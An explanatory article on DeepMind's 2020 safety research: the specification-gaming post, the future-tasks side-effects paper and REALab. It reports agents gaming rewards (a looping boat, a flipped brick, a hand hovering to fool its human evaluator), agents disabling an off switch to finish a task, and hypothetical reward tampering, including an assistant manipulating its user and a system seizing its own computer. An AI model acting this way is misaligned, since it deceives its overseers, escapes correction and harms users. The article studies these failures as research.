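# The DeepMind Safety Research blog in 2020: specification gaming, side effects and REALab

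## The blog and its April 2020 post on specification gaming

DeepMind Safety Research is a Medium blog where safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, explain their work to other machine-learning researchers. Victoria Krakovna, a member of DeepMind's safety team, announced the launch on 27 September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, written under her forum name, Vika (Vika, 2018). The first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorted the technical problems of AI safety into specification (getting a system to aim at what its designers want), robustness (keeping it reliable when conditions change or someone attacks it) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it once it runs). In 2020 DeepMind's researchers published three pieces of work mostly about specification: an April post on agents that exploit loopholes in their objectives, an October paper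 on discouraging needless side effects, and November work on REALab, a simulator in which an agent can tamper with its own feedback.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

All three rely on the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers train a program, called the agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning the current situation. In a boat-racing game, the state includes the boat's position and speed and which targets are still up. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that picks an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, in each state.

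Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, describe this in the standard way as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for about 0.37.

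The value function gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows a given policy. Klassen (2016) defines it in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* as V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], where E is the expected value and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. An optimal policy maximizes this value. The formula doesn't include the designer's intentions, which reach the agent only through the reward and the training environment.

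### The post and its list

DeepMind published the post on its own site on 21 April 2020. Krakovna was the first of its nine authors. The others, in alphabetical order, were Tom Everitt, Zac Kenton, Ramana Kumar, Shane Legg, Jan Leike, Vladimir Mikulik, Matthew Rahtz and Jonathan Uesato. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. King Midas's wish is an example, as is a student copying a classmate's homework for the marks. They count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the task specification, along with the reward function, so they can treat a badly scored boat race and a buggy physics simulator as the same kind of problem.

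The post drew on a collection of around 60 examples, most of them gathered before it was written. Krakovna had published a master list on her personal blog on 2 April 2018, in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). It merged existing lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and included a form through which anyone could submit a case. The list started with 30 entries and gained 20 more through the form. Krakovna estimated at that stage that it had taken her about ten hours. The list also reached readers well outside the field. In November 2018, Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) described simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to be fast but instead grew very tall and fell over, and a mushroom classifier that had only learned the alternating order of edible and toxic samples.

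Krakovna wanted many examples because people shown only one tend to answer that the designer should just close that loophole. With fifty examples, each loophole may look obvious afterwards, but few people would claim that they could have closed them all beforehand.

The post appeals to RL researchers mainly by granting that specification gaming can be a good sign. Someone who uses Atari games to test a learning algorithm wants to know whether it can find ways to score, so scoring through a loophole shows the algorithm's strength. For someone who wants a robot to stack bricks, exploiting a loophole is a failure. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this failure to the misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the algorithm. They conclude that building aligned agents, ones that achieve the outcome their designers intend, takes reward design as well as algorithm design.

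### Shaped rewards and the boat that never finished

The first cause of specification gaming that the post describes is poorly designed reward shaping. Shaping means rewarding an agent for progress along the way instead of only for the final result. It makes hard tasks learnable, because an agent that starts out moving at random may never reach the final result by chance, but it can also change which policy is optimal.

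The example is a boat in the game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an RL agent on the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the route. The agent steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

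Suppose such a loop gives a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Circling forever is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A bonus of 10 for finishing the race is worth less, even if the boat could collect it immediately, and eleven steps of circling already earn more than 10. To fix this, the designer would have to know about the loop, and could then raise the bonus well above 100 or cut the discount factor below 0.9, which would make the loop worth less than 10.

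Krakovna and colleagues mention briefly that shaping does no such damage when it is "potential-based", and a forum reader, Adam, asked for a sentence or two more. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced the idea. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the finish. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the agent gains reward when it moves to a higher potential and loses reward when it drops back.

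Take a loop through four places with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, and keep γ at 0.99. The three moves upward pay 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, so the boat still gets roughly 1 per step for progress. The fourth move, from potential 3 back to 0, costs 3. With each reward discounted by the time at which it arrives, the lap comes to

0.99 + (0.99 × 0.98) + (0.99² × 0.97) − (0.99³ × 3) = 0.

The same cancellation happens on any path. After T steps the shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. (A race that ends counts as a path that stays in its last state forever.) So the circling boat and the finishing boat get the same total shaping reward and differ only in task reward, which is 0 for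 the circling boat and 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.3, for a boat that finishes on its twentieth step.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes this as a guarantee that no cycle of states yields a net benefit. That is slightly too strong for a single lap, which can yield a small gain when potentials are negative and the discount factor is below 1. But every endless path from the same start gains the same total amount, so shaping gives no policy an advantage over another. Wiewiora also proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates of future reward are higher by Φ. This kind of shaping is harmless because it acts as a first guess about which states are good, which the learner can correct through experience.

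Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. This explained some failures that were already well known. Klassen quotes one from Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Jenner and colleagues later showed that the converse holds even when the designer can rule out many transitions as impossible. The guarantee assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the shaping signal in current systems often changes during training, and lists how the speed of this change relates to the stability of learning as an unresolved question.

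The boat is a slightly awkward example here, because the theorem preserves the optimum of an original reward when shaping is added to it, and in CoastRunners the target score was the only reward. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The DeepMind post calls the targets a shaping reward, which describes what the designers had in mind better than what they ran. A potential function could have preserved the optimum of a reward for finishing only if someone had first specified that reward.

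### Four more ways for a specification to fail

Specifying the final outcome is also difficult, which the post illustrates with a Lego stacking task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. A reward for the finished stack alone was not enough, so they tried several mixtures of partial rewards, with 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for the stack. They counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they assumed was possible only with the brick in the gripper. In one version they measured this height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

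Krakovna and colleagues use the case to show how much a full description of "red block on top of blue block" has to contain. The bottom face of the red block must be high, its top face must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. If any condition is left out, a degenerate solution may fit the description. They write that the agent was rewarded for the height of the bottom face, which misled at least one careful reader. Adam asked on the forum why the arm had not placed the brick upside down on the other one, which would have been higher still. Krakovna answered that the reward was a fixed sum for passing the 3 cm mark, so extra height earned nothing, and said she would correct the wording in a later version. The page on DeepMind's site still has the original sentence. Because the reward was a fixed sum, the Lego case is also as much a failure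 of reward shaping as of an incompletely specified outcome. Popov and colleagues report another shaping failure in the same experiments, similar to that of the boat in the lagoon. An agent held on to its brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

An obvious response is to stop writing rewards by hand and learn them from people, who can often recognise a good result even when they can't define one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked out how to do this at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network called the reward model learns to assign rewards that fit these choices. If the predicted rewards in the two clips sum to a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip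 is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). When a is 2 higher than b, that probability is about 88 percent. Meanwhile, the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward. The method needed human judgments on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

The reward model learns the human's mistakes along with the human's preferences. The DeepMind post shows a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the evaluator like a grasp. According to the post, a learned reward can also go wrong by generalising poorly to new situations, and further feedback can correct an agent that exploits such errors. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. That remedy works when the person can see what is wrong, but more comparisons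 through the same camera would presumably have reinforced the hovering hand's error.

Agents can also exploit simulator bugs. In the post's example, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are relevant to the real world, even though it has no physics engine to exploit, and this is probably the most useful argument in the post. They treat the bug as one instance of a false assumption about the domain, usually one that the designer never made consciously. For example, the designers of an RL system that optimises road traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent might find some. The more complex the task, the more of these assumptions go unexamined.

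The post uses the same imaginary traffic system to illustrate the last cause, reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever stores, computes or delivers its reward. Designers usually assume that an agent cannot affect its own task specification. This is true in a sandboxed simulator, but in the real world the specification always exists in physical form, such as a reward function on a computer or preferences in people's heads. A traffic system with satisfied users as its objective could earn high reward by giving good directions, or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. The post's most extreme example is a very advanced system that takes over its own computer and sets the reward signal to a high value. Reward tampering is the only cause for which the post gives no experimental example. When Krakovna looked back on her list, before it had grown to 60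 entries, she wrote that nobody yet had a real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents at the time had too few actions available. In November 2020, DeepMind's researchers introduced REALab, a simulator for studying the problem.

The post closes with three challenges: capturing the human concept of a task faithfully in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain (or designing agents that correct them instead of gaming them), and avoiding reward tampering. It mentions reward modelling and the design of agent incentives as approaches, and describes the problem as far from solved.

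### Better algorithms, and Move 37

Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as RL improves. If a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm misses it and produces a result closer to what the designer wanted. Correct specification can therefore matter more as algorithms get better, and researchers have to get better at specifying tasks to keep pace.

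The argument depends on the loophole being harder to find than the intended solution. CoastRunners fits reasonably well, since the boat had to time its circles in the lagoon to the reappearing targets, and a less capable learner might have done better by following the course. The Lego task suggests the opposite, because flipping the brick was easier than stacking it. A finished stack earned a reward of 1, compared with 0.25 for a grasp, so a more capable learner might well have gone on to stack. The post doesn't measure how often each pattern occurs, and says only that specification "can" become more important.

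An unexpected solution is sometimes exactly what a designer hopes for. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal. The post describes a spectrum of unexpected solutions, ordered by how correct the specification was, with Move 37 at one end and the flipped brick at the other. It acknowledges that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. In Go the rules settle who has won, so nobody needs to ask whether the move was what the designers meant, but for most tasks people have to look at the result and decide whether they like it. Krakovna made the same kind of judgment for the examples list when she went through the submissions and decided which were gaming and which were merely surprising.

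### The forum discussion

Two days after the post appeared, Fox (2020) linked to it in *DeepMind team on specification gaming* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. The full text, *Specification gaming* (2020), went up on the forum on 6 May, and Krakovna asked for comments at an online gathering of safety researchers.

The sharpest comment came from a reader named Koen, who tried to read the post as an RL researcher would. Its diagram of aligned agent design labels the box for algorithm design with the remark that specification gaming is valid there. Koen wrote that algorithm designers would conclude they had nothing to contribute from within that specialty, and he wondered whether the authors had really meant to issue "a non-call-to-action". The discussion at the gathering had produced one recommendation, to talk to safety researchers before deploying an RL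 system in the real world. Krakovna granted that the call to action could have been clearer. She wanted RL researchers to know that there is a broader problem of aligned design with hard unsolved parts, and that sufficiently advanced agents will need general solutions to those parts rather than patches.

Koen's reading is fair to the diagram but a little less fair to the text. The second closing challenge is to design agents that correct false assumptions instead of gaming them. The post explicitly presents this as a question about agent architecture, which is work for algorithm designers, though it suggests nothing specific for them to try.

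Another reader, John, thought the content mostly obvious to the forum's regulars but excellent for an undergraduate class new to the problem. He also doubted the division into three challenges, asking why designers who could capture the human concept faithfully would need to worry about the other two. Krakovna replied that the post was an accessible introduction for machine-learning researchers, and that its authors had not intended it to present new concepts or a principled breakdown. She still defended the division, arguing that even a reward function that expressed the task perfectly would have to run on some machine, rely on assumptions about the environment that might be false, and be within reach of an agent that might alter it.

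## October 2020: avoiding side effects by considering future tasks

Designers write a reward function to specify what an agent should achieve, and they rarely list everything it should leave alone. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot has no reason to go around it. *Measuring side effects* (Krakovna, 2019) defined a side effect as a disruption to the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could move the box without breaking it, whereas making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then need one for everything else in the room, including things nobody thought of.

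The blog had already covered the problem in *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which Krakovna linked on the AI Alignment Forum on 11 March 2019. The post compared several penalties. Each combines a baseline policy (a default course of action, such as doing nothing) with a measure of how far the agent's options depart from what they would have been under that policy. Relative reachability, DeepMind's own measure, penalises the agent for every state that has become harder to reach than it would have been under the baseline. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue various reward functions.

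Krakovna's forum posts include no such link for the paper that followed in October 2020. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau, Richard Ngo, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg (2020) tried to derive a penalty of this kind from a reason for caring about side effects. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Ngo (2020), in *What is past, and passing, and to come?*, described his part as mostly engineering and called the paper Krakovna's "brainchild".

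### Why rewarding reversibility fails

A common remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for staying able to return to its starting state. This protects the vase, because a robot that smashes it can't restore it. The remedy fails when the task is to make an omelette, because breaking the first egg makes the starting state permanently unreachable. The agent has then lost the whole reversibility reward, so it would lose nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire.

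Krakovna and colleagues start from a different question, which is why anyone minds a broken vase. Their answer is that someone may want the agent to do other things in the same room later, such as putting flowers in the vase. They therefore add an auxiliary reward for staying able to carry out future tasks that nobody has assigned yet:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · V\*ᵢ(s), where V\*ᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

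Here s is the current state, and each i is a possible future task, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state. F(i) is the probability of task i. The authors make every state equally likely to be the goal, so F(i) is 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that the best policy for task i needs to reach its goal from s, γ is the discount factor and E is the expected value. V\*ᵢ(s) is the value of task i to an agent that starts it from s. At γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of 0.73 and an unreachable goal has a value of 0. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, because the authors treat 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at each step. β sets the weight of future tasks against the current one.

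The reversibility reward is the special case in which the only future task is to return to the starting state. If every state is a possible goal, breaking an egg makes the goals that need that egg whole unreachable, and a kitchen fire makes far more goals unreachable.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) sets the weight β to the highest value at which the agent still completes its task. A NeurIPS reviewer worried that the agent would never cook breakfast, since it might need the eggs for a cake later. The authors agreed that this happens when β is too high. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent begins to act, though she warned that too large a step could skip the useful range. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) lists choosing this weight among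 the field's main challenges.

### Taking the diner's food

The auxiliary reward creates a new problem when something other than the agent can make future tasks impossible. For example, a person who eats a plate of sushi makes every future task involving that sushi impossible. The agent can keep those tasks possible, and keep the reward for them, by taking the plate away before the person eats.

Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They define it by setting the reward for the current task to zero, since an agent with no task should have no reason to depart from what happens by default. The auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if some policy then earns more auxiliary reward from the starting state than the baseline policy does.

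The paper's smallest example has two states, which could stand for uneaten and eaten sushi. The baseline policy leads irreversibly from the first to the second. Leaving aside the first step and some common factors, letting the meal happen is worth F(eaten), while preventing it is worth F(uneaten) + γF(eaten), where F is the probability of each goal and γ is the discount factor. If the goals are equally likely and γ is 0.9, these values are 0.5 and 0.95, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the meal. At this γ, the incentive disappears only if the "eaten" goal is at least ten times as likely as the other.

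To remove it, the paper adds an imaginary reference agent. After the real agent has spent T steps on its task, the reference agent starts from where the baseline policy would have led in T steps from the same starting point. Both agents then head for the goal of a future task, again only in imagination. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent gets its reward when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, where each action has a single certain outcome, the value of the task is γ^max(n, n′) if the agent is n steps from the goal and the reference agent is n′ steps from it.

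With γ = 0.9 again, if the agent is 3 steps from the goal and the reference agent is 5, the value is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the agent gains nothing from being closer. If the agent has made the same goal unreachable for itself, the value is 0, so it has lost 0.59. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, as with sushi that the diner eats by default, the value is 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent no longer gains anything by taking the plate away.

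This works in general because max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, so no policy can get more than γ^n′ from any goal at any step. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets γ^n′ every time, and no other policy can do better.

In deterministic worlds, the result also gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The relative reachability penalty is γ^n′ − γ^n when the agent is further from the goal than the reference agent, and zero otherwise, which equals γ^n′ − γ^max(n, n′). The agent can't change γ^n′, so minimising the penalty means maximising the new reward. On AXRP, Krakovna said she found it reassuring that the derivation produced a formula she had first chosen by intuition. She presented the paper as better theoretical grounding for existing ideas, which seems right, since its main additions are the argument from future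 tasks and a definition of interference that other researchers can criticise.

### Where the comparison should start

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both reset the baseline at every step, comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna had favoured this stepwise baseline, but the 2020 paper rejects it, using an example about a door.

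An agent has to go to the shop, and it must open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead can account for this when the agent opens the door, but the agent has to open it anyway. One step later, the default is an open door and a broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and has no reason to close it. If the baseline runs from the start of the episode instead, the agent is compared with one that is still at home, with the door closed and the vase intact. Closing the door then preserves the future tasks that involve the vase. Restarting the baseline at each step would also undermine the proof above, because the agent's own actions would change the reference agent's state.

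Running the baseline from the start can give the agent a bad incentive, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. By default the vase would have broken, so after collecting the reward the agent has an incentive to put it back. Krakovna and colleagues would handle this through the task reward, which could be given for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for taking it off the belt. Krakovna recalled that in her first version of this environment the agent also exploited the original reward by moving the vase on and off the belt repeatedly, until she changed the layout so that it couldn't catch up with the vase.

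Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, doubted that a task reward could do this for larger tasks. If an agent develops a cure for cancer, the people who live longer will change the world in countless ways, and nobody can list all of those as intended effects. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and said she had no good answer. She added that an agent that works continuously for years would have to compare the world with one in which it had done nothing all that time, and the comparison becomes less relevant as the two diverge. Resetting the baseline after each subtask might help, but she thought this was ad hoc.

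### The gridworld experiments

The authors tested the method in five small grids, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal or collecting a coin.

- In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner, and the agent can push it off the belt on the way to its goal.
- In Vase, the shortest path runs through a vase.
- In Box, a box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. When DeepMind (2017) introduced its safety gridworlds, two standard deep RL agents both took irreversible actions in the side effects environment.
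- In the two versions of Soko-coin, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent collects two or three coins among as many boxes, and can save time by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them.

All the agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Some computed the value of future tasks exactly, and others estimated it with a small neural network that takes a state and a goal. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects per episode in the other environments. Each average covers the last 1,000 episodes of training, over 10 runs for the exact agents and 50 for the network agents.

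| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

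The exact agent with a baseline made no mistakes in the four grids where it could run. The reversibility agent failed wherever the task required an irreversible act, as expected from the omelette argument. This includes Box, where even the careful route leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box. It avoided mistakes in Sushi only because the belt keeps moving, so the agent can never return to the starting state and has no reversibility reward to protect by interfering.

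The network agents better indicate how the method might scale, but their results are weaker. With three boxes, they cut side effects by about two thirds but still trapped the box in roughly one episode in five. They were also allowed to give up as much as a tenth of the task reward. The evidence on interference comes from one grid with one dish.

### What the proof leaves out

The no-interference proof covers only deterministic worlds. "Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks" illustrates the difficulty with an example in which a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should let the person break the vase in those cases and should not break it itself in the other 90 percent.

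In this example, the method gives the agent an incentive to interfere if its world and the reference agent's world draw their chance events separately. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it stops the person, that probability rises to 0.9. "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" suggests giving both worlds the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. The vase then survives in both with probability 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes, which removes the incentive. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

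The method also assumes that someone has supplied the baseline policy. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that doing nothing is a bad policy for a self-driving car. The authors replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, which for a car is sitting in the garage, and that it doesn't have to be safe or useful. This answer works if the episode starts in the garage. If it starts on a motorway, doing nothing probably ends in a crash, and the reference agent can then reach almost none of the future goals. The filter, which was meant to stop the agent from interfering with the diner's lunch, would then also remove most of its incentive to avoid side effects.

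The reviewers also questioned the simple grids and the simple future tasks, which give a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The authors replied that gridworlds are common in this research area, but agreed that more complex tests were important. They added that complicated tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that spares each of two vases can later do a task that needs both. Another reviewer thought the designer of a museum robot would need a separate future task for each statue, whereas reversibility would cover them all. The authors pointed out that returning to the start is one of the future tasks. They could have added that the designer doesn't have to list the statues, because once a statue falls, the agent can no longer reach any goal state in which it still stands. According to NeurIPS, the reviewers found the replies satisfactory and agreed to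 accept the paper.

Filan pointed out that the definition of interference specifies which policy should be best when the agent has no task, but doesn't rank the others, and that ranking matters once there is a task. Krakovna agreed, and called the definition a candidate that was "not the final answer". She also thought that no useful measure of side effects could be neutral about human values. If states include the position of every air molecule, the agent can hardly move without making some state harder to reach. She wanted the description of states to be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about, which requires some knowledge of those differences.

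### Larger worlds and other people

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in a much larger setting, the game SafeLife. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live and die by fixed rules, and a SafeLife level can have billions of states. The agent earns reward by creating or removing certain cells. Its side effect score measures how much it has disturbed green cells that don't affect its reward.

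Their agent maximises

R(s, a) − (λ/k) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the task reward for action a in state s, k is the number of auxiliary reward functions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. In SafeLife a single auxiliary reward was enough, and it came from a network trained to compress images of the game, with no information about which cells mattered.

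The benefit varied a lot by task. In the one task where new cells appeared at random, the agent earned 111 percent of the reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects of an ordinary agent trained with the same algorithm. In another task, it reduced side effects by only a quarter. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any change from the starting position, caused fewer side effects in some of the static tasks but usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. The results are still stronger evidence than DeepMind's grid experiments that preserving options can work at scale, but they apply to a stepwise penalty, which has the problem with the door.

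The absolute value in the formula penalises gains in the agent's options as well as losses. In tests described in the 2019 blog post, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch to finish their task, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. The future task reward penalises only losses, so it presumably shares this weakness, but the 2020 experiments didn't include an off switch.

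Turner later raised a more basic doubt in a note he added to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, his web page about the SafeLife paper. He wrote that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, since rewards shape what a network learns but don't necessarily become the network's goal. This matters less for DeepMind's exact agents, which did converge to the best policy for their reward, than for any large network trained the same way.

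Both methods protect the agent's own options, which may not be the options that people in the same environment need. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) replaced the agent's own future tasks with the expected future rewards of whoever uses the environment next. They compared this approach with a simplified future task method, without the reference agent, in a simulated shared kitchen. In one scenario, preparing food leaves traces of peanut. The future task agent spends one step on cleaning, which is enough for its own needs but leaves the kitchen unusable for the next cook, who has an allergy. The considerate agent spends two steps on disinfecting it. In another scenario, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, which it can reach easily but a shorter cook needs an extra step to reach.

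If future rewards keep their full value (γ = 1), the basic future task reward is a special case of theirs, in which the next user is the agent itself. Their version needs a weight for other people's interests and an estimate of what those people want and can do. A wrong estimate could lead the agent to harm them. In a test where two agents took turns making boxes, a small weight made the first agent return a shared key that the second one needed. With a large weight, it hauled materials for the second agent, which lowered their average reward.

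## November 2020: REALab and agents that can alter their own feedback

The future task method changes the reward that a designer writes, and assumes that the agent receives this reward unaltered. Two papers that DeepMind researchers released in November 2020 drop this assumption. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulator in which an agent can corrupt its own feedback by pushing blocks around. A companion paper by the same six people proposes a way to train agents so that they have no incentive to corrupt their feedback.

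### An assistant that changes its user

Kumar and colleagues' running example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's reported satisfaction. The assistant can raise its ratings by being useful, but also by changing the user. For instance, it could encourage a dependence on addictive games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and therefore to satisfy. The tampering problem, as the researchers call it, is how to design agents that pursue a given objective when the agents can influence every mechanism that describes the objective to them.

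The evidence for this kind of influence was mixed in 2020. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding that recommendation algorithms could shift how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes, but note that most large experiments had found only mild effects on political polarisation, in both directions. Some of their other examples involve no persuasion, such as an AI running a trading firm that could alter the function that computes its net profit, so that the books show $1 million in assets that would sell for $10.

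Standard RL excludes such cases because it assumes that feedback is secure, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. This holds in CoastRunners, where the boat has no action that edits the score. Standard RL also uses the same reward to train and evaluate the agent. Kumar and colleagues split these roles between an environment designer, who sets the true reward used only for evaluation, and an agent designer, who chooses the feedback that the agent learns from. This feedback could be rewards, demonstrations or opinions on proposed actions. The choice matters because the true reward may be a poor training signal if the agent can corrupt its feedback.

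### One step in a corrupt feedback MDP

The corrupt feedback MDP (CFMDP) puts these changes into the standard model. It consists of an ordinary MDP with a true reward function r, plus a set of queries the agent can make, a set of possible answers and a corruption function c. The agent designer then adds a feedback function δ (delta). A single step goes as follows:

1. In state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ and submits a query Kₜ.
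2. The feedback provider, such as the user, replies with the true feedback Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The action moves the environment to a new state, Sₜ₊₁.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), which may differ from Dₜ₊₁.

Suppose the assistant recommends a game and asks the user to rate that recommendation. It deserves 2 out of 10 by the preferences the user had before any manipulation, but the user is now absorbed in the game and reports 9. The corruption depends on the state after the action, so an action can corrupt the feedback about itself.

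### Rewards made of blocks

REALab, a recursive acronym for "REALab Embedded Agency Lab", turns this model into a 3D world. The agent sees the world in first person and walks around collecting apples. The feedback provider can give a reward only by writing it into a register, a physical object that stores a number, usually as the distance between two blocks along one axis.

The agent can push or carry these blocks like any other object. Suppose the reward is 1, so the provider places the second block 1 unit from the first. If the agent pushes the second block 3 units further away, it reads a reward of 4 until the provider next writes to the register. If it instead moves the first block 3 units in the opposite direction, every later reading is 3 too high, because the provider keeps placing the second block relative to the first block's original position. This crudely models a user whose preferences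 have permanently changed.

The corruption comes from the simulator's ordinary physics, so researchers don't have to list the possible ways of tampering in advance. They can measure corruption as the difference between the number written and the number read. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback intact, for example by bumping into a block. They therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline agent on both corruption and true reward.

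### Gaming and tampering

Kumar and colleagues separate tampering from reward gaming. In reward gaming, the designer's feedback misrepresents what the designer wants. In tampering, the feedback is accurate when it leaves the provider, but something corrupts it on the way to the agent. For example, an AI that manages an economy might earn reward based on a list of economic indicators. It would be gaming the reward if it sacrificed something important that isn't on the list, and tampering if it changed the survey methods so that reported unemployment fell. For REALab, the researchers assume that feedback is accurate when given, so that they can study tampering separately.

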